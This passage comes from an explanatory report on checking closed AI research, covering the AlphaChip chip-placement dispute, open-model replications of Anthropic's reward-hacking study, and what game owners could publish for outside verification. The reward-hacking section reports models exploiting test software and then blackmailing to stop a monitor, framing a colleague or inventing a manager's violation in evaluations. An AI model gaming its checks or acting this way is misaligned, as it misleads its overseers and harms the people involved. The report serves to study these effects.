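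A defender of the original paper can still raise several objections. The converted Ariane files lack the timing data needed for a full evaluation, and the other 7 nanometre designs use an academic process rather than the commercial TSMC process used in Google's public Ariane design. The main experiments also omit DREAMPlace, a newer cell-placing program that Google now recommends, because Cheng and colleagues wanted to test the 2021 method. Jiang, Songhori and colleagues had already combined DREAMPlace with the agent in *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and compared the result with other programs on public designs. Most importantly, the agent might do better on TPU blocks, which resemble the designs it was trained on. No outsider can test this, although Cheng and colleagues list no remaining gap beside any of the criticisms they answer.

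### Evidence from inside Google

Google employees can test the agent on TPU blocks, and they have reached opposite conclusions. Goldie and colleagues report that another Google team reproduced the *Nature* results before the company released the code. But a second group of Google researchers tested the agent on 20 TPU blocks and 17 public circuits and argued in an unpublished 2022 paper that well-run annealing was better. A Google committee refused to approve that paper for publication because it found that the experiments did not support the conclusions. Neither the reproduction nor the committee's review gives outsiders the data to judge who was right.

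Google also kept using the agent. By Goldie and colleagues' count, it supplied 10 layouts for one generation of TPU, 15 for the next and 25 for the one after that. A company has little reason to put bad layouts into chips worth billions of dollars, so this is decent evidence that the agent is useful. It does not show whether annealing with the same amount of computing would have done as well. Goldie and colleagues also describe a blind trial in 2020 on 20 blocks, in which the agent beat one commercial tool by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with the rest tied. They could not publish the details because the tools' licences forbid public comparisons.

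### What *Nature* decided

In September 2023, *Nature* warned readers in a note on the paper that its performance claims were in question and under investigation. An article that had introduced the paper in the same issue was retracted by its author. A year later, *Nature* removed the note and published an addendum to the paper. At the same time, Google DeepMind released the pre-trained network and named the agent AlphaChip.

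Goldie and colleagues say the investigation found entirely in their favour, and quote a letter from an editor who saw little that needed correcting. Markov maintains that the addendum answers none of the major concerns. He adds that a network with undisclosed training data raises a new concern, because that data might have included the test designs. The editors' decision shows that they found no reason to correct the paper, but it can't replace a test that outsiders can repeat.

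Markov also relays allegations of fraud that a former Google employee made in a lawsuit over his dismissal. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct, and cite a court declaration that the former employee told a Google investigator he had no evidence for his suspicion. They add that Markov did not disclose that he had co-written the unpublished Google paper he relied on, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. The experiments don't show whether anyone was dishonest, because a method can lose to annealing in a fair test even if everyone who reported on it acted in good faith.

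Cheng and colleagues knew of no published outside reproduction of the *Nature* claims as of November 2025. Researchers continue to develop the approach. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits AlphaChip as the first to treat macro placement as a reinforcement-learning problem, but criticises how much experience it needs. Markov notes that no reinforcement-learning method finished in the top five of an open placement contest in 2023, though this is weak evidence about Google's agent in particular.

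The public evidence now favours annealing on the designs that outsiders can use, but the 2021 results on TPU blocks remain unchecked. Google could test those results without publishing the designs by running Cheng and colleagues' public annealing program on the original TPU blocks and reporting its proxy costs and final measurements beside the agent's. The program runs on one ordinary server and took under 12 hours for each design Cheng and colleagues tried.

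## Can findings about reward hacking in company training environments be checked outside?

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a language model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training also began to behave badly in unrelated situations. The tasks came from Anthropic's training environments, and outsiders have neither those environments nor the trained models. During 2026 several groups looked for the same effect in open models. Most reproduced the cheating, but only some reproduced the wider bad behaviour.

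### Coding tasks as environments

A coding agent receives a problem, writes a program and submits it. In longer tasks, it also runs commands and uses the output to decide what to do next. Test software then runs the program and gives a reward, often 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) distinguishes these automatic checkers from reward models.

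Several of the studies below used a training algorithm called GRPO, in which the model attempts the same problem several times. Each attempt's reward $r_i$ becomes an *advantage*

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is its standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight attempts pass, the passes get about +1.73 and the failures about −0.58. If all eight pass, there is nothing to learn from that problem. The formula takes no account of how an attempt passed, so it reinforces a cheat as strongly as an honest solution.

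The task set is an environment in the same sense as Pong because it supplies the starting problem, the computer's response to each command and the reward. When the agent submits only once, the environment is mostly test software, and small details of that software determine whether a cheat works.

Measuring reward hacking therefore takes more than the original test software. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) counts a submission as a confirmed hack only if it contains a known exploit, passes the ordinary tests and fails a stricter test that the exploit can't bypass. An outsider would need the submissions and both sets of tests to recompute a company's hacking rate this way.

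### What Anthropic reported

The Anthropic paper is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). *Emergent misalignment* means that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. Earlier researchers had produced it by training models to write insecure code.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, gives the fullest outside account of the design. They rebuilt the experiment at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The coding tasks had three exploits, each of which made the test software pass a program that did not solve the problem. The model learned about the exploits either from its instructions (the *prompted* setting) or from invented articles, papers and blog posts that Anthropic first trained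 it on (the *document* setting). Anthropic then trained the model with reinforcement learning on the coding tasks and gave it six tests of misaligned behaviour. Some were plain questions, for example about its goals, and others were staged situations in which it could gain something by harming someone.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov say the misalignment was strong and consistent across all of Anthropic's tests, and included sabotage and cooperation with malicious people. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) more cautiously reports it in "some evaluations". Yudelson and Ivanov list three remedies that worked: preventing the hacking, adding varied safety training based on human feedback, and *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that the exploits are acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still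 hacks, but the behaviour doesn't spread, possibly because the model is no longer doing something it has been told is wrong.

Anthropic withheld the trained policy $P$ and the environment $E$, but outsiders know the measures $f$ well enough to reuse the tests and many of the prompts. Anthropic's six tests don't use the production coding tasks, so outsiders could rerun them with the trained models alone, whereas the measures for *Bleeding Edge* depended on the game. Outsiders would also need Anthropic's environments to test whether the hacking *caused* the misalignment, because they would have to train the model again with the exploits removed.

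Anthropic has the usual commercial reasons not to release either, and a model trained to misbehave could also be dangerous in public hands.

### Rebuilding the experiment with open models

Golechha and colleagues had to build their own materials, so their work is a replication in the terms used here, although they call it a reproduction. They trained two sizes of Olmo 3, whose developers publish every stage of its training, and two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. For the tasks, they took hard programming-contest problems from a public collection and added the same three exploits. For the document setting, they generated about 70,000 documents.

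In the prompted setting, all four models learned to hack under most training configurations, despite instructions not to. In the document setting, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The table shows the share of misaligned responses in some of the runs where models learned to hack.

| Run | General questions | Questions about alignment | Blackmail to stop a monitor | Framing a colleague | Combined score |
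|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, documents, seed 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, seed 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, seed 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, seed 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |
| Olmo 32B, prompted | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7% | 27% | 6.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompted | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18% | 4% | 4.1% |

Most of the effect comes from one test, which supplies 84% of the top combined score. In this test, the model works as a trading assistant and learns that the firm will expand the model's role if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. The model can then invent a violation. The random seed also makes a large difference. Two runs of Olmo 7B that differed only in their seed scored 65% and 39% on this test.

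The combined scores look too low. Golechha and colleagues dropped two of Anthropic's six tests because they didn't suit open models, but every combined score in the table equals the sum of the four remaining rates divided by six, as if the dropped tests had scored zero. Dividing by four would raise the top score from 12.8% to 19.3%. The overall pattern would stay the same, but comparing these scores with those from other studies could mislead readers.

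Golechha and colleagues also trained control models on the same tasks with the exploits disabled. The increase in misalignment over this control was clear for Olmo 32B but less clear for Olmo 7B, because the 7B control had also drifted towards misalignment. They conclude that reward hacking was consistent but emergent misalignment was not.

Yudelson and Ivanov found even less. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a wider range of coding tasks and never told the models about the exploits. Both models learned to hack, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" first. Both still scored about zero on Anthropic's six tests, except that Kimi sometimes failed the blackmail test, as it had before training. Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to provoke misalignment by telling a model during training that hacking was evil and forbidden. The model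 hacked anyway and still showed no wider misalignment.

The clearest positive result comes from Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so an honest solution would usually fail. They gave the model hints about the exploits and repeated the training five times. Misalignment rose clearly only in the runs that learned to hack. Inoculation prompting kept it close to the level of models that had never hacked.

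AISI had also tried inoculation prompting and seen no clear benefit. But it trained only one small model, once with each prompt, and misalignment was low to begin with, so the prompting had little to reduce. Jose and Stastny's result is better evidence, though it covers only one model in one environment.

The researchers also tried to inoculate the model with about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. But once it had learned to hack, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in the four document-trained runs and from 0.25 to 0.36 in the five others. Nine runs can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, so chance alone would put the four highest scores in the smaller group about 0.8% of the time. Interviewing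 the document-trained model would have suggested the wrong outcome, and the researchers found the right one only by training it in an exploitable environment.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, saved copies of open models at many points during training on exploitable coding tasks and measured how well each copy understood the gap between passing the tests and solving the problem. This measure explained 77% of the variation in misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding. However, both quantities rise during training, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Understanding rose about 45 steps before misalignment did, which fits a causal explanation but doesn't establish one. The correlation also doesn't show how large the misalignment was.

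Halfway through training, Beigi and colleagues also switched the environment to complete tests that the exploits couldn't pass, and the share of attempts that were hacks fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps. When they switched back after 80 steps, hacking passed 25% again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Outsiders can't run this experiment on Claude, because it requires control of both the model and the tests.

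Even the hacking doesn't always appear. Hu and colleagues saw it in all four open models they trained, both with prompts and with documents. But *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, reports that the group's models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for exploits.

Some evidence may be unpublished. In the comments on *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, one reader claims that several private attempts to produce the effect failed, but gives no details. Another quotes an OpenAI write-up in which a model showed no misaligned behaviour on two of Anthropic's tests. This result is weak evidence against Anthropic's finding, because the OpenAI model had rarely succeeded at hacking during training.

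### Why the results differ

None of these studies is a close replication, because each changed the model, the tasks and the training, and most also changed the tests of misalignment.

| Study | Models | How models learned of the exploits | Wider misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Claude | Prompt or documents | Strong |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Prompt or documents | Uneven, mostly on two tests |
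| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS 120B | Found them in training | About zero |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Prompt, with or without documents | Clear increase |
| Beigi and colleagues | Mainly Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Found them in training | Rises during training |

The choice of model probably explains part of the difference. In AISI's prompted setting, Olmo became more misaligned and GPT-OSS 120B hardly changed, although both had the same training tasks and tests. GPT-OSS 120B also showed no effect on Yudelson and Ivanov's very different tasks. They did make it misaligned, however, by training it directly on examples of insecure code.

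The small effects in Olmo may also be due more to the model than to the method. When AISI trained Olmo 32B on insecure code, the established way to produce emergent misalignment, its combined score rose by only about 4 percentage points. If that method barely works on a model, a weak result from reward hacking in the same model is little evidence about Claude. Golechha and colleagues suggest that open models may have a weaker sense of who they are, and so may be less likely to go from "I did something bad" to "I am bad".

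It is unclear how the variety of tasks affects misalignment. Golechha and colleagues suspected that their models had just memorised three exploits and that more variety would produce more misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov used more variety and found less misalignment. They suggest that a model facing many different exploits might learn a set of separate tricks, while one that repeats a single cheat might come to treat cheating as part of its character. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

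They also wonder whether misalignment requires documents that introduce reward hacking as a concept before training. That seems unlikely to be the whole answer, because Jose and Stastny got misalignment from prompts alone, and Beigi and colleagues saw it rise in models that had received neither prompts nor documents.

Training settings may also matter. AISI compared runs with and without a *KL penalty*, which discourages a model from moving far from its starting point. With a higher penalty, Olmo still hacked, but it showed less misalignment, and its written reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem. AISI compared very few runs, so the pattern could be due to chance.

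The studies also measure misalignment differently, and their measurements rely partly on closed models. AISI found that Anthropic's original graders sometimes marked confused or evasive answers from open models as misaligned, so it wrote a stricter standard. AISI, Jose and Stastny, and Yudelson and Ivanov all used versions of Claude to grade answers. If Anthropic withdraws those versions, nobody will be able to repeat the grading exactly.

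When a rebuilt experiment fails to reproduce a result, the failure is usually weak evidence. These failures are more informative than most because the models did learn to hack, which rules out the most obvious way for the experiment to go wrong. They are good evidence that reward hacking doesn't always lead to broad misalignment, but weak evidence that Anthropic's result was wrong.

Anthropic could narrow down the possible explanations without releasing Claude or its environments. It could train Olmo on its production tasks, or train Claude on AISI's public ones, and publish the misalignment rates on the same tests. If Olmo became strongly misaligned on the production tasks, the tasks or Anthropic's training methods would be responsible. If Claude became strongly misaligned on the public tasks, the result would not depend on the production environments.

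Researchers have already repeated at least one Anthropic experiment on an open model. In the original study, Anthropic trained a model to exploit biases in reward models while hiding that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released an open version, with its training data, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Their team included researchers from the original study, so the replication was not an independent check, but anyone can now test the open model.

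### Human preference data

Outsiders can't exactly repeat one of Anthropic's remedies, safety training based on human feedback, without the human judgements it used. Companies keep most such data private, with a few older exceptions. In 2022 Anthropic published comparisons in which people had chosen the more helpful or less harmful of two replies from its early assistants. OpenAI has published comparisons of summaries and of answers from a model that searched the web. PRISM, an academic dataset from 2024, links people's ratings of many language models to a survey about the raters.

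These datasets are useful for research on methods. Anyone can train a reward model on Anthropic's early comparisons and test whether a new algorithm exploits its mistakes. Researchers can also use PRISM to check whether a reward model trained on one group's ratings predicts another group's. But the people in both datasets rated ordinary conversations with older models, so their choices give little guidance on how people would judge a current agent that has spent an hour editing software.

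Even a company's claim about the accuracy of its reward model is hard to assess without the data. Suppose each person independently picks the more popular of two replies 80% of the time. Two people then agree in $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$ of cases, and a perfect reward model predicts only 80% of individual choices, so an accuracy of 75% would be close to the best possible. If people agreed more often, 75% would be poor. An outsider needs several people's ratings of the same replies to judge how good the accuracy is.

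Companies also disclose little about their data in general. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 and reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data is one of the subjects companies are most secretive about. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* gives examples of the wider decline: Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google published its Gemini 2.5 report late.

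The two averages aren't directly comparable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports adding indicators, making several others stricter and scoring four of the 13 companies for the first time. The newcomers probably don't explain the whole fall. If the other nine companies had averaged 58, the newcomers would have needed an average just below zero to bring the overall figure down to 40. Stricter scoring could account for much of the fall.

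A higher score wouldn't necessarily help someone repeat an experiment, because a company can disclose where its preference data came from and how it paid the raters without releasing any of the ratings.

### Public collections of training environments

Outsiders can use shared environments instead of building every one from scratch. Prime Intellect, an AI company, runs the Environments Hub, where people share training environments for language models. OpenEnv, a project from Meta and the AI platform Hugging Face, provides a common interface that lets the same training program work with many environments. If researchers name the exact version of the environment they used, others can run the same tasks and tests and read the code behind them.

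Such collections are useful for checking one open study against another, but much less useful for checking Anthropic's result, because nobody outside the company can tell which public tasks resemble its production tasks. Ordinary training environments may also lack what a study of reward hacking needs: a known exploit, a stricter test that catches it, and a repaired version for training a control model. Even an environment that is good for studying hacking may not show anything about wider misalignment. *Countdown-Code* (2026), for example, introduces an environment in which a model can edit both its solution and the tests, but the paper explicitly leaves out deliberate deception.

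AISI released most of what another team would need, including its environments, documents, prompts, settings and some trained models. It did not release its training code, which depends on internal systems, but it wrote instructions for repeating the training with a public library. Jose and Stastny also built their environment to be open.

Yudelson and Ivanov published their trained models but share their environments only on request. They worry that AI companies will train on many public environments without checking them carefully, and that commercial models would then learn to cheat from theirs. This is a serious reason to withhold an environment, unrelated to profit or privacy. The concern applies less to AISI's three exploits, which were already public. Sharing on request is a reasonable compromise, since another team can still repeat the work.

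Public environments can also become less useful over time, because a future model's training data may already include the tasks and exploits. A team that repeats the study with that model would not start from the same conditions as the original study. Keeping the original open models available avoids this problem.

The released materials already allow a more informative experiment than any replication so far. A team could train Llama 3.3 70B on AISI's tasks and Olmo 32B on Jose and Stastny's, run each combination with several seeds, and give every model the same misalignment tests. If Llama became misaligned on both sets of tasks and Olmo on neither, the stronger effect would probably be due to the model. If both models became misaligned only on Jose and Stastny's tasks, it would probably be due to the environment.

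## What can be published in place of the game or the player data?

An owner who keeps a game or its players' recordings private can publish something less sensitive, such as the agent's actions, the code that measures its behaviour, or a runnable copy of the game without its source code. Each substitute lets outsiders check only some claims. The smallest, the minimal trace, is also one of the least useful to people who don't have the game.

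### Minimal traces

A minimal trace, from which a deterministic environment can regenerate a whole run, is the list

$$(s_{\text{init}},\,s_0,\,a_0,\,a_1,\,\dots,\,a_n)$$

where $s_0$ is the first state, each $a_t$ is an action, and $s_{\text{init}}$ contains every setting that affects how the environment behaves. For CartPole, an exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, Müller-Brockhausen and colleagues list ten settings, including gravity, the length of the pole and the random seed.

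In one experiment, an agent trained on Pong for a million steps while both a full trace and a minimal trace were kept. The full trace took up about 94.6 GB and the minimal trace 7.5 MB. Nearly all of the difference comes from the pictures, which take 100,800 bytes each, while an action takes about eight. Regenerating the full trace took 321 seconds, or 6% of the training time. A checker can then calculate a statistic the paper left out, such as the median reward, or watch the game that caused a strange jump in a graph.

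Replay can fail even when everything is public. In BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, 5 of 100 replays diverged from the original run because of rounding errors, while the other environments had no failures. At that rate, a checker who replayed 30 runs would have a 79% chance of at least one mismatch ($1-0.95^{30}$), even if the published results were correct. Owners could reduce the confusion by publishing each run's total reward and a few intermediate states, which would show where a replay diverged.

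A successful replay shows that the actions earn the reported reward, but not that the agent chose them. Müller-Brockhausen and colleagues acknowledge that a person or a hand-written program could have produced the sequence. If the owner also releases the policy, a checker can give it each regenerated screen and look up the probability of the recorded action. A policy that never chooses at random should match every action. For one that does, the recorded actions should on average be about as surprising as the policy's own choices:

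$$\frac1n\sum_t-\log P(a_t\mid s_t)\;\approx\;\frac1n\sum_t \mathcal{H}\big(P(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy, the average surprise of the policy's choices on that screen. An expert's moves would probably fail this test, because many of them would be moves the policy rarely makes. The test can't reveal whether the owner ran 1,000 games and published the best 100. Announcing the random seeds in advance would make this selection harder.

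All of these checks require the environment, so for a closed game only the owner or a host with access can make them.

A game's source code doesn't have to be public for others to recreate a run. TrackMania, a commercial racing game, has deterministic physics, so it can recreate a run from the name of the level and the player's inputs. Its leaderboard uses such replays to verify records. Many other games can't do this, even for people who own a copy. Müller-Brockhausen and colleagues note that the replay system in Unreal Engine, a widely used set of tools for building games, can play back stored data but doesn't automatically recreate a scene from actions alone.

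Owners of closed games could still usefully publish minimal traces. The files are tiny, and once outsiders have copies, the owner can't quietly replace a bad run. Müller-Brockhausen and colleagues recommend a file-sharing system that identifies each file by a code calculated from its contents, so any change is obvious. If the game later became public, as the MuJoCo simulator did, anyone with the right version could replay the old runs.

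### Full traces, video and feature code

A full trace is useful without the game because it already contains the observations and rewards. It can also include game internals. Sharma and colleagues' figures for how often their *Bleeding Edge* agent was alone with three of the characters come from 534 one-minute runs. Suppose a file stored three coordinates and a health value for all eight characters, ten times a second, at four bytes a number. It would take up

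$$534\times600\times8\times4\times4\text{ bytes}\approx41\text{ MB}$$

Outsiders could use the file to recompute how often the agent was alone and check whether the result changes with a different distance threshold. The file is small enough that the cost of publishing it doesn't justify withholding it.

The agent's file would cover only half of the comparison with people. For the human half, the owner could publish a table with one row per game, listing finished measurements such as the share of time spent alone. Readers could check the averages and see how much people vary without seeing anyone's movements, but they would have to trust that the owner had measured each game correctly.

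Video is good for spotting odd behaviour, such as an agent that walks into a wall, but it leaves out the actions and any values the screen doesn't show. Researchers can estimate the actions with an *inverse dynamics model*, a network that infers which keys the player pressed from the frames before and after. In *Pixels to Play*, Yue, Green and colleagues (2025) used one to label public gameplay videos. A model trained on these videos and a tenth of their labelled recordings predicted human actions much better than one trained on the tenth alone, but worse than one trained on all the true labels. Estimated actions are therefore useful for training but can't replace a record of what the player did.

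*Feature code* is the program that turns a trace into measurements. Publishing it would settle the questions that Sharma and colleagues' written descriptions leave open, such as whether a credited kill counts as a completed fight, although code that looks correct can still measure the wrong thing.

In *Game2Player*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an AI coding agent modify existing web games so that other programs could read their internal state, and then write code to measure a player's progress through set tasks. In one game, *There Is No Game*, the measure got stuck at 0.9 after a letter fell off the screen, which made all nine of the game's tasks wrong. The coding agent's own tests missed the fault, and a second agent found it by playing. Jiang and colleagues then audited 145 tasks in 20 games. Even after repairs of this kind, only 72% were correct when one OpenAI model had built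 them and 94% when another had. Human researchers may make fewer mistakes, but readers can check feature code much better if they have some full traces to run it on.

### Trained weights

Outsiders who have the trained weights and a public environment can measure the agent's score again and test it in situations the original researchers never considered. They also need the software that prepares the agent's inputs and carries out its actions, because small differences in that software can change how the agent plays.

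Yue and colleagues found that their agent received slightly different images in live play than in training. The training videos were compressed, unlike the live images, and the programs for training and live play used different functions to shrink the images. The researchers corrected for both differences. Someone who downloaded only the weights and wrote a new resizing function could get a weaker agent and wrongly conclude that the paper's results were exaggerated.

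Reusing random noise caused a more serious failure in *GameWAM* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The agent turns random noise into a short plan, carries out the first part and then plans again. When the researchers used the same noise for every plan, some noise samples made the agent turn on the spot, and in severe cases it completed almost no tasks. Drawing fresh noise for each plan largely solved the problem without changing the model's weights.

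For language models, the software that connects the model to the game also decides which controls and how much history the model gets. Jiang and colleagues tested six models on GameWorld, a benchmark of 34 browser games, using both their own software and the benchmark's. GLM-5.3-Flash averaged 48.6% progress with their software and 34.5% with the benchmark's. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did better with the benchmark's software, averaging 71.8% compared with 64.3%. A published score for either model means little unless the software is public too.

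Other groups with access to a model can test it on games that its developers didn't choose. Jiang and colleagues ran GameScaling-9B-S3, which another group had trained on gameplay, on 50 new web games. It averaged 9.6% progress, compared with 14.3% for the general-purpose model Qwen3.5-9B. This suggests that GameScaling-9B-S3's game training didn't carry over well. But Jiang and colleagues had to adapt its software to their games, and they were comparing it with a model of their own, so its developers might get a better result.

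### Samples of human play

A random sample of recordings is enough to estimate how often people do common things, but a sample chosen for interesting moments can badly distort the estimate. Suppose players spend 40% of their time near an enemy, and attack in 30% of those moments but only 2% of the others. The true attack rate is 13%. If the data's owner picks clips so that 80% of the sample is near an enemy, an outsider will calculate 24%, and an agent that attacks exactly as often as people do will appear to attack too rarely.

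Researchers often have good reasons to select clips this way. Guo and colleagues trained their agent mostly on moments close to events in the game, because long recordings contain a lot of aimless walking. Without this selection, the agent's success rate on a small set of Minecraft tasks fell from 50.7% to 38.0%. An owner who published only the selected clips would help others repeat the training but would misrepresent how people play.

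Samples also contain less information than their size suggests, since consecutive moments in one person's game are similar. The public WHAM sample has 1,024 sequences of 100 steps. If a measurement has a correlation of 0.2 between steps in the same sequence, the sample is worth

$$\frac{1{,}024\times100}{1+99\times0.2}\approx4{,}900$$

independent steps instead of 102,400. That is still plenty for common actions but may not be for rare ones. Owners can make a sample more trustworthy by explaining how they chose it and publishing the same summary figures for the full dataset, so that outsiders can compare the two.

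Even a perfectly representative sample of recorded play can make a poor agent look good. Yue and colleagues' early agents predicted human actions well on recordings but played badly. People hold keys down for many frames, so a network can score well by copying the previous action. At 20 frames a second, if a player changes keys once a second, copying is right 95% of the time. The researchers discovered the problem only by letting the agent play, and they fixed it by hiding past actions from the network. Someone with the weights and the recordings but no game could easily have missed the problem.

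### Builds that run without source code

Owners can also release a compiled copy of the environment, which people can run but can't easily read or edit. *Using Unity to Help Solve Intelligence* (Ward, Bolt and colleagues, 2020) describes how DeepMind packages environments made with Unity, a commercial game engine. Each package is a Docker container, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run. The program runs as a server. An agent sends the server a request to create a world, joins it, and then repeatedly sends actions and receives the observations it requested.

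Ward and colleagues also let researchers set the time between frames, with a default of 33 milliseconds, to keep the computer's speed from affecting the results. A Unity game normally adjusts this interval to keep up with the clock, so a slow computer simulates the physics more coarsely. Old versions of a game can also run beside new ones, which would help with games that change during a study, as Dota 2 did.

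Their test environment, in which an agent collects apples and avoids lemons, produced 445 frames a second on an ordinary processor. At that speed, the 1,000 ten-second episodes in Jelley and colleagues' jumppad test, played at 30 frames a second, would take about 11 minutes. *Bleeding Edge* is a much more demanding game and would run more slowly, but a packaged build would let outsiders who have the agent's weights rerun the whole test.

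How much outsiders can measure with a build depends on what its owner exposes. If the build returns only images, they can compute scores but not how far a character is from its teammates. They also can't read the rules. A hidden limit on episode length, like the one that inflated the Atari scores for Atlantis, would not appear in any file they could open, though they might discover it by timing episodes. Outsiders sometimes recover more, as Cheng and colleagues did when they reverse-engineered the compiled parts of Google's chip-placement code, and a studio might refuse to release a build for that reason.

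Ward and colleagues support their approach by listing published studies that used it, on subjects such as memory and stacking blocks, which show that it works for many kinds of task. They don't report any outside group using a package to reproduce a result, so the benefit for reproducibility is plausible but not tested in their paper.

### Rewriting a game to expose its internal state

Sometimes outsiders can run a game but can't see enough of what happens inside it. The standard research software for Atari games imitates the original console. It can output the picture or the console's 128 bytes of memory, but those bytes have no labels such as "ball" or "brick". In *TOYBOX*, Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) rewrote several of the games so that a researcher can save the state, change it and continue from there.

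They used their version of Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, to test a well-known claim. If the ball gets through a gap in the wall, it bounces around above the bricks and earns points quickly. DeepMind's researchers had suggested that a good agent learns to dig such a tunnel on purpose. Foley and colleagues trained two agents with the PPO algorithm, one for 10 million steps and one for 50 million, and tested three expectations with 30 trials in each situation:

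| Expectation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can quickly hit the last remaining brick | Leave one brick, in every possible position | Mixed: from about 20 steps to 400, with no clear pattern |
| The agent can return a ball launched at any angle | Change the launch angle | Mostly supported |
| The agent finishes a tunnel when it can | Leave one brick blocking a tunnel, in every possible position | Rejected |

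In the tunnel test, the agents sent the ball to their usual places regardless of where the gap was. The first favoured the right side of the screen and the second favoured the middle column. Both had respectable average scores, 407 and 777 out of a possible 864, so no one could tell from the scores alone that they weren't aiming. The researchers could run the test only because they could edit the game.

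Foley and colleagues trained new agents, with a different algorithm, in a rewritten game, so their result doesn't show that DeepMind's agent lacked the skill. The rewritten game looks almost identical to the original, but the researchers say that matching it bug for bug is nearly impossible because so much of an Atari game depends on the console's hardware. Minimal traces could help measure the difference. A researcher could play the same actions in both versions and record how long the two games continue to match.

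Breakout is small, and anyone can compare a new version with the original. *Bleeding Edge* would be far harder for outsiders to rewrite, but its owner could release just the part that an experiment used. The jumppad study used one small island and one character. Ninja Theory might publish those with little commercial risk, since nobody would buy the game for the island alone. The graphics would have to stay the same, because the agent learned from them.

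Modifying an existing game is another way to expose its state. Jiang and colleagues used coding agents to do this for 568 web games, often without the original source code. They don't distribute the modified games because most belong to creators who haven't licensed them for redistribution. Publishing only the modifications might avoid this problem, if users could download the same version of each game themselves. The method currently covers only single-player games that run offline in a browser, so it wouldn't work for an online console game.

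### Human play recorded for research

Researchers can avoid many of the privacy objections to publishing *Bleeding Edge* matches by recruiting people who know from the start that others will use their play. Jiang and colleagues did this on a small scale with 15 participants, who made 302 attempts at tasks in web games. The researchers told them that their screen and inputs would be recorded for research. They captured only the game itself and stored names separately.

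Minecraft has the best-known public collections of this kind. Microsoft owns this game too, but researchers can connect agents to it through tools such as Malmo. MineRL, from 2019, is a large set of human demonstrations and became the basis for competitions. OpenAI later paid contractors to play while software recorded their screens and inputs, and released the recordings with its Video PreTraining (VPT) project. Yue and colleagues explain that VPT used these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which then labelled a much larger collection of online videos. Outsiders can therefore repeat the first stage with the contractors' recordings, but would also need the videos to repeat the whole project.

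The VPT recordings have proved useful for purposes their creators didn't plan. They came without task instructions, so Guo and colleagues found events in the recordings, matched them with written instructions and trained their agent on the result. A public dataset with enough detail lets outsiders define new features $f$ and apply them to the same human play.

BASALT, a series of Minecraft competitions, uses tasks that a program can't easily score, such as making a waterfall and taking a picture of it. People judged the results by comparing pairs of attempts. The BASALT evaluation dataset contains human demonstrations and such comparisons, so researchers can study what people do and what they prefer. The judgements apply only to the attempts people saw, so testing a new agent requires new judges or a model that predicts their choices.

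Zhang and colleagues point out that when each team collects its own human data, differences in players' skill, equipment and instructions can change the results. A shared dataset removes this source of variation, but it can't include feedback that depends on how the agent is improving. A teacher may praise a clumsy first attempt and later criticise the same behaviour, and nobody can record those reactions before the agent exists.

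Researchers also can't learn much about the players of one game from public data on another. Recordings of contractors building houses in Minecraft don't show whether *Bleeding Edge* players stay with their team. Even within one game, paid players may behave differently from those who play for fun. Researchers can use these collections to test methods for comparing agents with people, and the data fully supports claims about the people and the game it covers.

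### Releases and promises

Recent projects on game-playing agents differ in how much outsiders can obtain. Guo and colleagues write that they "will publicly release" their code, datasets and weights, as far as other people's licences allow, but they don't specify which parts the licences might exclude. Until the files are available, nobody else can test the agent that reportedly completed 46.6% of more than 800 Minecraft tasks. Other teams do have access to Minecraft and the VPT recordings, so they could try to replicate the work from the paper.

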